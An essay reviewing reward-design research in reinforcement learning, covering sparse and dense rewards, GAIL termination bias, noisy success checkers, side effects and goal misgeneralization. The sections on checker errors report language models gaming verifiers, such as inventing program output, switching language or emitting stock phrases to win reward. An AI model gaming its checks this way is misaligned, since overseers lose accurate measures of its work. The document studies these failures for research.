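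Reward sparsity may be a poor guide to a task's difficulty, as *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) argues. The paper measures sparsity as the share of possible transitions that earn more than the usual reward. This share doesn't depend on how often an untrained agent makes those transitions, so two equally sparse tasks can differ greatly in how often the agent succeeds by accident.

Vasan and colleagues estimated from their simulations that about ten accidental successes in 20,000 steps would be enough for learning. They then trained four real robots from camera images with a penalty of −1 per step. One mobile robot looked for a green sticky note and another for its charger, while one arm moved towards a red target and another towards a bean bag. The bean-bag arm had about 13 accidental successes with a time limit of either 3 or 6 seconds, and about 8 with a limit of 30 seconds. All four robots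 learned their tasks within 60,000 to 160,000 steps, with five runs each.

On the two arms, the researchers also compared the final minimum-time policies with policies trained on a guiding reward. This reward depended on how much of the camera image the target filled and how central it was, so it differed from the guiding reward in the simulation. The minimum-time policies were only marginally faster, although they kept the target in view for longer. They did better in simulation too, but the robot results don't support a twofold or threefold gain.

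### Ending episodes early or dragging them out

Imitation learning, in which an agent learns by copying an expert's demonstrations, offers a simpler test of how rewards interact with the end of an episode. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the agent's reward depends on D. Two common formulas for the reward are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative. Both give a higher reward for actions that look more like the expert's, but each extra step in an episode raises the total reward under the first formula and lowers it under the second.

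Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, illustrate the problem with a perfect discriminator that gives R for every expert action and 0 for any other. An agent one step from the goal can finish and receive R. Or it can alternate wrong and right actions for ever without finishing, which returns

γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²)

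This is greater than R whenever γ is above about 0.618. At γ = 0.9 it is 4.7R, so the agent gets a higher return by never finishing.

The experiments compared the two formulas in five grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, the episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. In DoorKey, the agent must first find a key and unlock a door. In the other three worlds, a mistake can also end the episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the agent hasn't opened the red one. In DistShift, touching lava ends the episode.

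A comparison condition fixed D at 0.5, which gives the agent the same reward on every step whatever it does. The success rates below come from three runs with 20 test episodes each.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, +0.69 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant, −0.69 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| −log(1 − D), always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
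| log D, always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log D − log(1 − D), either sign | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The constant rewards contain no information about the task, so their sign alone explains the difference in the agents' behaviour. The agents with a positive reward never reached the goal, even in an empty room. Those with a negative reward tried to end the episode as soon as possible. In Empty, this meant going to the goal. In RedBlueDoors, the quickest way to end the episode is to open the blue door, so the agents had the same incentive as the agent that jumps into the pit. In GoToDoor, they went to the nearest door, which is red about a quarter of the time. Jena and colleagues give the success rate there as 25 per cent in their text, but 38 per cent in their table.

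The constant penalty, which differs from the step penalty only in its scale and in applying to the last step, also had a success rate of 25 per cent in DoorKey. Only reaching the goal ends an episode early there, so quitting early can't explain the failures. More likely, the agents rarely found the key and the door during training. A low success rate can therefore come from a reward that favours the wrong ending or from poor exploration, depending on the environment.

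Jena and colleagues recommend the last formula in the table, which can be positive or negative. It did best in the worlds with several endings, but its advantage over log D was two to seven test episodes out of 60. Because there were only three runs, this is modest evidence that it works better.

In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) reduce the problem to three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them for up to ten steps, or enter the third and end the episode early. Every step earns +1 in one version of the task and −1 in the other. Freire and colleagues trained three existing implementations of GAIL on demonstrations from an optimal expert, 15 times each. Two implementations prolonged the episodes in both versions, so they matched the expert when steps earned +1 but did worse than random when steps earned −1. The third was biased toward ending episodes early.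 Testing on only one version of the task could therefore make a biased implementation look perfect.

### Learning speed and final behaviour

Reward functions with the same optimal policy can still differ in how fast agents learn from them. Sowerby and colleagues drew about ten million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and lava, and kept the 5,000 that made one chosen policy optimal. They then trained agents on these reward functions for 10,000 steps and counted how often each agent's preferred action matched that policy. The counts varied widely across the reward functions.

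On a row of 60 states, agents learned faster from the step penalty than from the goal bonus. All value estimates started at 0. Under the step penalty, trying an action lowered its estimated value, so the agent moved on to actions it hadn't tried. Under the goal bonus, the estimates stayed equal until the agent happened to reach the goal. More frequent feedback did not always help. Agents that received a slightly smaller penalty at every third state learned more slowly than agents that received the same penalty at every step and a reward at the goal.

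Some recent studies compare sparse rewards with *dense* ones, which give feedback on almost every step. Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to rotate a crystal until it was within five degrees of a chosen orientation, using only X-ray images. If d₀ is the starting angle from the nearest target orientation and d_t the angle after step t, the dense reward is

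100(d_{t−1} − d_t)/(d₀√t)

This relative reward gave more credit for early progress. The agent also received 100 for reaching the target within 50 steps. The researchers compared this reward with a sparse one that gave −1 per step and the same 100 at the target. In five runs with each reward on a simulated cubic crystal, agents learned more slowly from the sparse reward but performed equally well by the end.

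Sparse and dense rewards performed equally well here because a crystal can usually turn almost directly towards its target, which makes the angle a good guide to the number of steps left. Relative credit agrees with the goal when the distance it uses is exactly the number of steps left. The two rewards would be less likely to perform equally well in a world with fences and trains.

Dense rewards can also lead to better results on a sparse measure. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) introduces a training method and compares it with existing ones, including on two tasks where a simulated arm reaches for a position. When the researchers retrained one existing method with a distance reward but still tested it under the original sparse reward, the gap between it and the new method shrank by a factor of 3.6, based on eight runs. The dense reward therefore seems to have helped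 the agent learn the original task.

These arms only had to reach a target position, so almost every movement changed their distance to it, and a distance reward gave useful feedback from the start. In Andrychowicz and colleagues' tasks, the arm had to move an object, and the reward depended on the object's position, so it didn't change until the arm touched the object. This may be one reason distance rewards did so much worse there.

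Other studies combine several kinds of reward. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) varied the weights of a distance term, a completion bonus and an effort penalty for a simulated human arm that points at targets and presses buttons. The distance term was crucial for reaching the target. Without the bonus, agents often touched buttons from the side, or trembled too much to keep a fingertip in the target for the required time. *Robust Brachiation on a Life-Sized Dual-Arm Robot Using Waypoint-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a robot to swing from bar to bar. When rewarded for its current position, the robot tended to stall where small movements hardly changed the reward. Rewarding progress and success instead encouraged it to keep moving towards the target.

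A designer can also change the reward during training. *From Sparse to Dense* (2025) trained agents in a maze with a sparse reward and then switched to a dense one. In six runs, these agents had shorter episodes during training than agents with the other reward schedules, and their results varied less than those of agents with only the dense reward. But an agent that trains long enough after the switch will tend towards the best policy for the dense reward, so starting with a sparse reward doesn't correct a dense one that favours a slow route.

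### What trained agents can show about agreement

Agreement concerns only the best policies, so an agent that takes a slow route may just need more training. An agent that goes straight to the goal may not have discovered a pit that would give it a higher return, so its behavior doesn't prove agreement. With more training, the agent could find the pit and stop going to the goal.

An experiment also tests only some goals and states. Even for those, if an agent always goes up before it goes right, we can't tell from its behaviour whether going right first would have earned the same return. The reward with an extra 0.01 for upward moves would pass any test that measured only the number of steps to the goal.

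However, an experiment can lead to a counterexample. When outcomes are certain and a trained agent takes a slow route or misses the goal, the designer can compare the agent's return with the return from the shortest route. If the agent's return is at least as high, as it is for the jump into the pit, the reward does not agree with the goal. If the shortest route has the higher return, the agent has not found the best policy for its reward, so its behaviour doesn't show that the reward is at fault. Few of these studies report both returns.

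Another option is to compare the reward functions themselves. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes comparing rewards through trained policies as indirect and computationally demanding, and discusses an alternative called EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021. EPIC removes any potential-based shaping from two rewards and then measures how closely the remaining rewards correlate. This avoids training, but it can miss the effect of the rule for ending episodes. Correlation ignores constants added to a reward, so EPIC treats the step penalty and the goal bonus as identical, even in a world with a pit, where they can favour different actions.

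## Experiments with success tests that make mistakes

In a simulator, the success test can read the exact position of every object. On a real robot, it may have to rely on a noisy position sensor or an image classifier, and both make mistakes.

Suppose outcomes are certain, the agent receives the step penalty, and the episode ends when the agent reaches a state that passes the success test. The proof that the penalty favours the shortest route then applies to all states that pass the test, whether or not they satisfy the goal. The agent therefore heads for the nearest of these states.

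A false positive adds a state to this set. In the nine-cell grid with the goal at (3, 3), suppose a camera-based test wrongly registers success at (2, 1). An agent at (1, 1) can enter (2, 1) in one step for a return of 0, while reaching the true goal takes four steps and gives a return of −2.71, so the agent stops at (2, 1). The same error is harmless when the agent starts at (3, 2), because the true goal is one step away and (2, 1) is two steps away.

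A false negative removes a state from those that pass the test. If only one state satisfies the goal, no state passes, and every action returns −10. If several states satisfy the goal, a false negative does less harm because the others still pass. Suppose the goal is any cell in the right-hand column and the test wrongly fails (3, 1). From (1, 1), the nearest cell that passes is now (3, 2), three steps away instead of two. The agent still reaches the column, though it may enter it a step late.

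### Random errors on a robot arm

Lin and colleagues tested both kinds of error on a robot arm that has to move its tip to a point in space. In some runs they changed negative rewards to positive ones with a fixed probability (false positives), and in others they changed positive rewards to negative ones (false negatives). The agents still learned the task when the false negative rate was very high, but their performance fell sharply as the false positive rate rose.

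Their explanation is that a false positive encourages the agent to keep returning to the wrong state. This doesn't fit the trial well, because random flips are equally likely in every wrong state. If p is the probability of a flip, random false positives raise the average reward in every failing state to R₋ + p(R₊ − R₋). The goal's average reward is still higher by (1 − p)(R₊ − R₋), and random false negatives leave the same difference. When all episodes have the same length, neither error changes the best policy.

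A likelier cause is that failures far outnumber successes early in training. If the arm is at the target on one step in 100, a false positive rate of 20 per cent produces about 20 false passes for every true one. A false negative rate of 20 per cent removes one true pass in five and adds no false ones.

If the errors are systematic, such as a camera always misreading the same pose as a success, the agent can learn to seek out that pose, and more training makes this more likely.

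### Accepting only exact matches

Lin and colleagues therefore built a success test with no false positives, which passes only if the camera image is identical to an image of the goal. This assumes that identical images mean identical states, which could be false if the arm hid the object from the camera. In a continuous world, two images almost never match exactly, so the test rejects nearly every real success.

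The agent got its positive rewards from relabelling instead. In 45 per cent of the training examples, the researchers replaced the goal with the next image the agent saw, which guarantees a match. In another 45 per cent they used a later image from the same episode, and in the rest they kept the original goal. They also discarded examples with a negative reward if the value estimate was high enough that the agent had probably reached the goal.

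They prove a limit on how much the false negatives can delay the agent. Let t be the fewest steps needed to reach any state that satisfies the true goal, and d the most steps needed to get from one such state to another. The agent could go to the nearest of these states and then on to the exact target, which takes at most t + d steps. The best policy for the exact-match reward reaches the target at least this fast, so it satisfies the true goal within t + d steps.

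Suppose the goal in the grid is the right-hand column and the goal image shows (3, 3). From (1, 1), t and d are both 2. Going up twice and then right twice is a shortest route to (3, 3), but it enters the column only on the fourth step, the latest the bound allows. If the column were 100 steps away and d were still 2, the agent would take at most 102 steps to enter it. If the agent can't get from the nearest goal state to the target, d is infinite and the bound sets no limit.

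In the hardest test, a simulated robot had three pushes to move a 15-link rope into the shape shown in an image. Agents trained on exact matches did nearly as well as agents whose reward came from the simulator's true state. Three methods that based the reward on learned image features failed, and Lin and colleagues suggest that those agents exploited states that earned high reward without achieving the goal. Each result comes from only two runs.

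False negatives still caused problems, though. On a real arm, training with exact matches eventually diverged when the researchers didn't balance the examples or filter out likely errors. The researchers attribute this to the large number of negative rewards, many of them false.

### Vision-language models as judges

Designers now often use vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to judge whether a robot has completed its assigned task. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of both kinds of error by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robotics data. The model gave a robot 2 out of 5 after it had successfully opened a drawer, and 5 out of 5 when it was still holding a toy above the towel where the toy belonged.

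A designer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a vision-language model labelled too many attempts as successes when asked for a plain yes or no. Counting an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives. A stricter threshold can also reject more real successes, and the exact-match test is an extreme case of this.

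*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that such models gave high rewards even when the researchers had altered the attempt or the instruction so that the two no longer matched. To isolate the effect, the researchers simulated a reward model with access to a game's internal state and added false positives to it. Agents trained with these errors learned much more slowly and did worse than agents with no instruction-following reward, a condition the paper treats as 100 per cent false negatives. The agents without that reward still had another reward to learn from, whereas an agent whose only reward came from a test that failed everything would learn nothing.

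A success test that makes mistakes can still be good enough to train an agent. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), researchers trained agents only on a vision-language model's reward and recorded the true reward separately. Both rewards rose during training, with a consistent gap between them. The researchers did not see the true reward fall while the model's reward kept rising, but they note that this holds only within their training budget.

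### Prompts as goals and checkers as success tests

Most of the recent experiments on faulty success tests concern language models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model answers a prompt, and an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. The checker may compare a number with an answer key, run a program against tests, or be another language model. In goal-conditioned terms, the prompt sets the goal, the text written so far is the state, and each new piece of text is an action. SAT holds when the finished answer is correct, and the checker is the success test.

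The analogy is weaker for speed, because the usual reward doesn't depend on the answer's length and so doesn't favour the shortest answer that passes. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. The model then becomes more likely to write the answers that scored above average. A false positive therefore affects training if the model already writes that kind of answer sometimes, whatever its length. Relabelling is also harder, because a wrong answer to one maths problem is rarely the right answer to another problem worth learning.

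Checkers both reject correct answers (false negatives) and accept wrong ones (false positives). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies and find that rule-based maths checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, for example because of unexpected notation. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 per cent were correct. On one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker had a false negative rate of 10.4 per cent and no false positives, while a language model used as a checker had 16.2 per cent false negatives and 33.6 per cent false positives.

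### Random errors in language-model training

On average, a correct answer earns 1 minus the false negative rate, and a wrong answer earns the false positive rate. The difference is

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, predict that a model improves when J is positive, drifts when J is 0 and gets worse when J is negative. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Python problems and randomly flipped the test results. Before training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of new problems. The table shows the average over five runs for each setting.

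| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, but only by 1.4 points. Rad and colleagues connect this to their result about late training, but that result predicts the opposite, faster progress when there are no false negatives. Their formula for the speed of learning explains the difference better. For a given accuracy, speed is proportional to J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 12.8 per cent of answers are correct, σ is 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so learning is 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives. Almost every reward is then 0, and the few correct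 answers that pass stand out. Once more than half the answers are correct, the formula predicts faster learning with only false positives.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also flipped test results on Python problems, but for all the sampled answers to a prompt at once. With 20 per cent of these groups flipped, an 8-billion-parameter model scored within 1 point of the 89.0 per cent it reached with correct rewards, and with 30 per cent flipped it lost about 2 points. The confidence intervals allow for larger losses. These flips make both errors equally common, so they can't show which is worse.

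A designer who knows the error rates can correct for random errors. Subtracting the false positive rate from each reward and dividing by J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, gives correct answers an average of 1 and wrong answers an average of 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) develops this kind of correction and a second that needs only the false negative rate. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. The second correction failed in a study where the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, because those errors weren't random.

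### Errors a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic checker errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They added each error to an otherwise exact checker and used that checker to train Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new problems.

| Error in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
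|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Fails correct answers with a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Fails correct answers without that marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Passes answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

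Systematic false positives harmed training much more than systematic false negatives. The models could usually avoid a false negative by changing how they wrote. When the checker failed every correct answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both still improved at arithmetic. False positives, by contrast, rewarded the models even if they didn't improve. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every answer passed by about step 50, so the rewards no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

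With random errors, there was no consistent asymmetry. Qwen lost more from false positives, and OLMo lost more from false negatives. The formula above fits OLMo's result, since OLMo's accuracy was above one half for much of its training, but it does not fit Qwen's result.

The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much its errors harmed the models. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, the checker made fewer errors at first, but the models ended up less accurate. The harm also depended on how likely a model was to write something that triggered the error. When the trigger was the word "python", some models exploited it by writing code and inventing its output. A version of Qwen trained to follow instructions never wrote the word, so the error did not harm it.

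These errors were artificial, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied false positives that occur naturally in a widely used set of Python problems. The original tests average three per problem, and a later project added about 105 more per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems, using either the original tests or the added ones for the reward. There were five runs of 400 steps each.

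The original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new problems, the models trained on the added tests scored only 0.20 points better than those trained on the original tests, with a confidence bound of 0.75 points. About half the rewarded false positives were actually wrong programs. Zhang found that their share didn't grow during training and that untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. Each false positive was specific to one problem, so the model had no general trick to learn. The results cover small models and short training, and larger models might find such a trick.

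Language models used as checkers can have more general weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that often accepted stock opening phrases. After training against it, 94 per cent of a model's outputs were "Thought Process:". They also describe a comparison by Huang and colleagues on maths problems. A rule-based checker, whose errors were mostly false negatives, led to lower final accuracy. With a fine-tuned language model as the judge, the reward and the true accuracy diverged at about step 450. The asymmetry between false positives and false negatives therefore holds where the model can find and repeat a false positive. Gupta and Joshi caution that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

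### Errors in carefully reviewed tests

Even tests that experts have reviewed can contain many errors. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, which hidden tests then check. Software engineers selected the problems from 1,699 candidates, and three people reviewed each candidate to remove unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of the 138.

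That percentage covers only the audited problems, which make up 27.6 per cent of the set. It corresponds to 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of all 500. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so correct fixes that used another name failed. The audit was likely to find mostly false negatives like this one, because it looked only at problems the model had trouble passing. It would tend to miss tests that accept wrong fixes, since those make a problem look solved. Gupta and Joshi report a separate audit that looked for such tests. For 28.5 per cent of the problems it sampled, that audit found a wrong fix that passed.

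OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4 per cent of the set), while engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent are broken. For 9.4 per cent of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

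Researchers use both sets to evaluate models, so the audits don't show what training on these tests would do. Some of the faults are in the prompt. If the prompt leaves out a requirement that the project's maintainers had, the tests may match the intended goal while the prompt does not. Loosening the tests would then make them agree with the wrong goal, so the designer should correct the prompt instead.

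## Experiments where the reward is right and the behaviour is still unwanted

Even if the reward agrees with SAT and the success test is always correct, an agent can still do something its designer doesn't want. It may damage something that SAT leaves out, because SAT doesn't fully match the intended goal. It may also learn a policy that isn't optimal for its reward, which can make it look as if it is competently pursuing a different goal or seeking risk. In the worked examples, γ is again 0.9.

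### Damage on the shortest route

A vase stands in cell (2, 1) of the nine-cell grid, and the agent breaks it by entering that cell. A state now records the agent's cell and whether the vase is intact. The agent starts in (1, 1), the goal is (3, 1), and SAT depends only on the agent's cell. Under the step penalty, the direct route returns −1 and breaks the vase, while the route around it takes four steps and returns −2.71. The agent therefore breaks the vase. It would do so even to save a single step, because when the reward agrees with the goal, only the fastest actions are optimal.

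A reward that agrees with SAT doesn't protect the vase even when avoiding it takes no extra steps. If the goal is (2, 2), the agent can go through (1, 2) or through the vase, and both routes take two steps. The reward has to give both routes the same return. If the designer deducts 0.01 for a broken vase, the reward no longer agrees with SAT, because it excludes one of the fastest actions.

The designer could instead keep the step penalty and change SAT, so that the goal is to be in (3, 1) with the vase intact. Breaking the vase then leads to a dead end with a return of −10, and the shortest route to the goal goes around the vase. *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning* (2025) covers tasks of this kind, where the user can name both a goal and regions to avoid after the agent is trained. This only works for hazards that somebody has thought of, and a real room contains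 many things besides the vase that the agent could break.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a test of whether an agent avoids harmful side effects that its reward does not penalise. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal cell. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it stays for good, or take a longer route that pushes it to the right, from where the agent could push it back. The agent gets 50 for entering the goal and −1 per step, so it earns more by pushing the box into the corner. The researchers score the agent on a separate *performance function*, which it never sees. This function subtracts 10 from the reward if the box ends up in a corner, or 5 if it ends up against a wall.

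The short route takes five steps and the careful one takes seven. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the environment, reports a reward of 45 and a performance score of 35 for the short route, and 43 on both measures for the careful one. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps with 20 runs each, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to collect high reward regardless of whether the box could move back.

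One objection is that the test is unfair because it judges agents on a function they can't observe. Leike and colleagues reply that real designers will also leave things out of their rewards, so it is worth looking for agents that act on the spirit of an instruction. They expected both algorithms to fail, since neither has a mechanism for handling this problem. The experiment therefore shows what an incomplete SAT leads to, and gives researchers a way to measure how well remedies work.

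### Rewarding the agent for keeping other goals within reach

A remedy needs some general notion of damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because somebody may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. They add a reward for how easily the agent could still reach other goals:

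r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σ F(i) V_i(s)

Here V_i(s) is the average of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent would need to reach goal i from state s. F(i) is the probability that goal i comes next, and the researchers make every state equally likely to be that goal. D(s) is 1 in a final state and 1 − γ elsewhere, so the added return over an episode is β times a weighted average of how reachable the other goals were.

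The grid with the vase has 17 states: nine cells with a broken vase and eight with an intact one, since the agent can't stand in the vase's cell without breaking it. Once it breaks the vase, it can never reach the eight intact states. With the goal bonus and β = 1, the two routes return

direct: 0.90 + 0.43 = 1.33

way round: 0.73 + 0.77 = 1.50

The agent now goes round the vase when β is between about 0.5 and 68. Above that, it gets more reward by wandering forever around the centre of the grid, where most other goals are close, than by finishing its task. Krakovna and colleagues therefore choose the highest β that still lets the agent finish.

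The added term is meant to break agreement with SAT, because the agent will prefer a careful route only if a faster one is no longer optimal. With potential-based shaping, the agent would still break the vase, because shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

An older remedy rewards the agent only for being able to return to its starting state. That gives no guidance when the task requires an irreversible step. For example, an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. Once it has broken one, it can't return to its starting state, so it loses no further reward if it also sets fire to the kitchen.

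The future-task reward also gives the agent an incentive to stop other people from changing things. If a person is about to eat some sushi, every future goal that involves the sushi will become unreachable, so the agent gains by taking it away. Krakovna and colleagues correct for this by imagining a second agent that has done nothing since the start. If the real agent would need n steps to reach a future goal and the idle one would need n′, the reward is calculated from the larger number. The real agent then gains nothing by preserving a goal that would have become unreachable anyway. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, when outcomes are certain, the added reward alone never favours anything over doing nothing.

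The experiments tested these rewards in small grid worlds. In Sushi, the unwanted behaviour is taking the dish off a conveyor belt. Box is an environment from Leike and colleagues. In the coin worlds, the agent may trap boxes while collecting two or three coins. The table gives the average number of unwanted events per episode at the end of training.

| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
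|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks and idle agent, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks and idle agent, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact version with the idle agent avoided every unwanted event, but it ran out of memory in the world with three coins. The approximate version estimates V_i with a neural network that takes the goal as an input, much as goal-conditioned agents do. In that world, it still trapped about one box per episode, compared with three with no added reward. These results are encouraging, but the worlds were very small, and the researchers tuned β separately for each agent in each world.

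The designer also has to define "doing nothing" and decide when the comparison starts. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, the agent opens a door to leave the house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. Some related methods compare each state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the previous step on. Once the door is open, the broken vase counts as the normal outcome, so the agent has no reason to close it. Comparing with an agent that never left the house avoids this problem.

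Even then, according to *Be Considerate* (2021), the added reward depends on the agent's own ability to complete future tasks. An agent that locks a door and keeps the key can still reach every state, so it loses almost none of that reward, even though the people who live there can't get in.

Other researchers have tried larger worlds and better-controlled penalties. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) uses SafeLife, a game on a large grid where patterns of living cells grow and die by themselves and the agent can disturb them just by coming near. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises actions for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other rewards. The paper replaces the fixed penalty weight, which plays the same role as β, with one that adjusts during operation, and gives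 formal guarantees on how often violations occur. The designer would then not have to choose the weight, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a violation.

### Goals that coincide during training

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that, unlike those in the side-effect experiments, did not do what their reward favoured. The agents were trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else earns a reward. This is the goal bonus on a different scale, and the agent can see the goal in the image of the level.

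Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with a coin at the far right. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still handled the enemies and obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what earned reward in training.

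This can happen even when the reward agrees with the goal, because agreement concerns the actions with the highest Q\*, and the learned policy may choose others. When the coin is in the middle of a level, going to the coin has the highest Q\*, so the reward is still right and the agent's behaviour is suboptimal under that reward. But in the training levels, "go to the coin" and "go right" lead to the same actions and earn the same return. The training data therefore didn't favour either, and the agent learned to go right, which was easier to learn.

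Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent's goal was to reach the end wall, where the coin had always been, by letting it pass through the wall. It kept moving right in all 114 cases. Yet the part of the network that estimates value gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. Different parts of the agent had therefore learned different substitutes for the intended goal, and "go right" describes only its behaviour.

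How often an agent gets the coin is a poor measure of whether it aims for the coin, because the coin is often on its path anyway. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023, *CoinRun*) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A simple program that always moves right, with or without a jump, got it in 55.50 per cent. The researchers also saw the trained agent jump against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind the agent.

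Armstrong and colleagues then tried their own remedy, ACE, which collects images from 50 of the new levels without any reward and works out two rewards that fit the training data. A person picks the right one, and the agent trains on it in the new levels. The agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of the test levels, or 65.42 per cent when it pursued the average of the two rewards without a person choosing. They describe the first figure as a more than fourfold improvement, but this compares the two agents' leads over the simple program, and the number of coins rose by about a fifth. The result is hard to check because ACE is proprietary and some of its inventors work for the company behind it.

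More varied training is a simpler remedy. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level could later find coins anywhere. These results are the best reason to expect less trouble in goal-conditioned learning, where agents normally train with many different goals.

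But varying the goal in one respect doesn't help with another. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the goal was a yellow line that appeared in random places. When a red line and a yellow gem replaced it, the agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. The reward doesn't determine which choice is wrong, because the designer never specified whether colour or shape defined the goal. SAT itself is incomplete, so this case belongs partly with the broken vase.

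*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few informative training levels may not be enough. Suppose the goal in the nine-cell grid is (3, 3) in 99 training episodes out of 100 and (1, 3) in the other. Under the goal bonus, an agent that ignores the goal and always goes right and then up to (3, 3) loses 0.9 in the rare episode, so its average loss is only 0.009. If training stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can end with this policy. If the goal is later always (1, 3), the agent fails every time.

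Their first theorem generalises this. If returns lie between 0 and 1, and the share of training levels that separate the goal from its substitute is no larger than the permitted error, then some acceptable policy pursues the substitute. Whether training finds such a policy depends on the learning algorithm.

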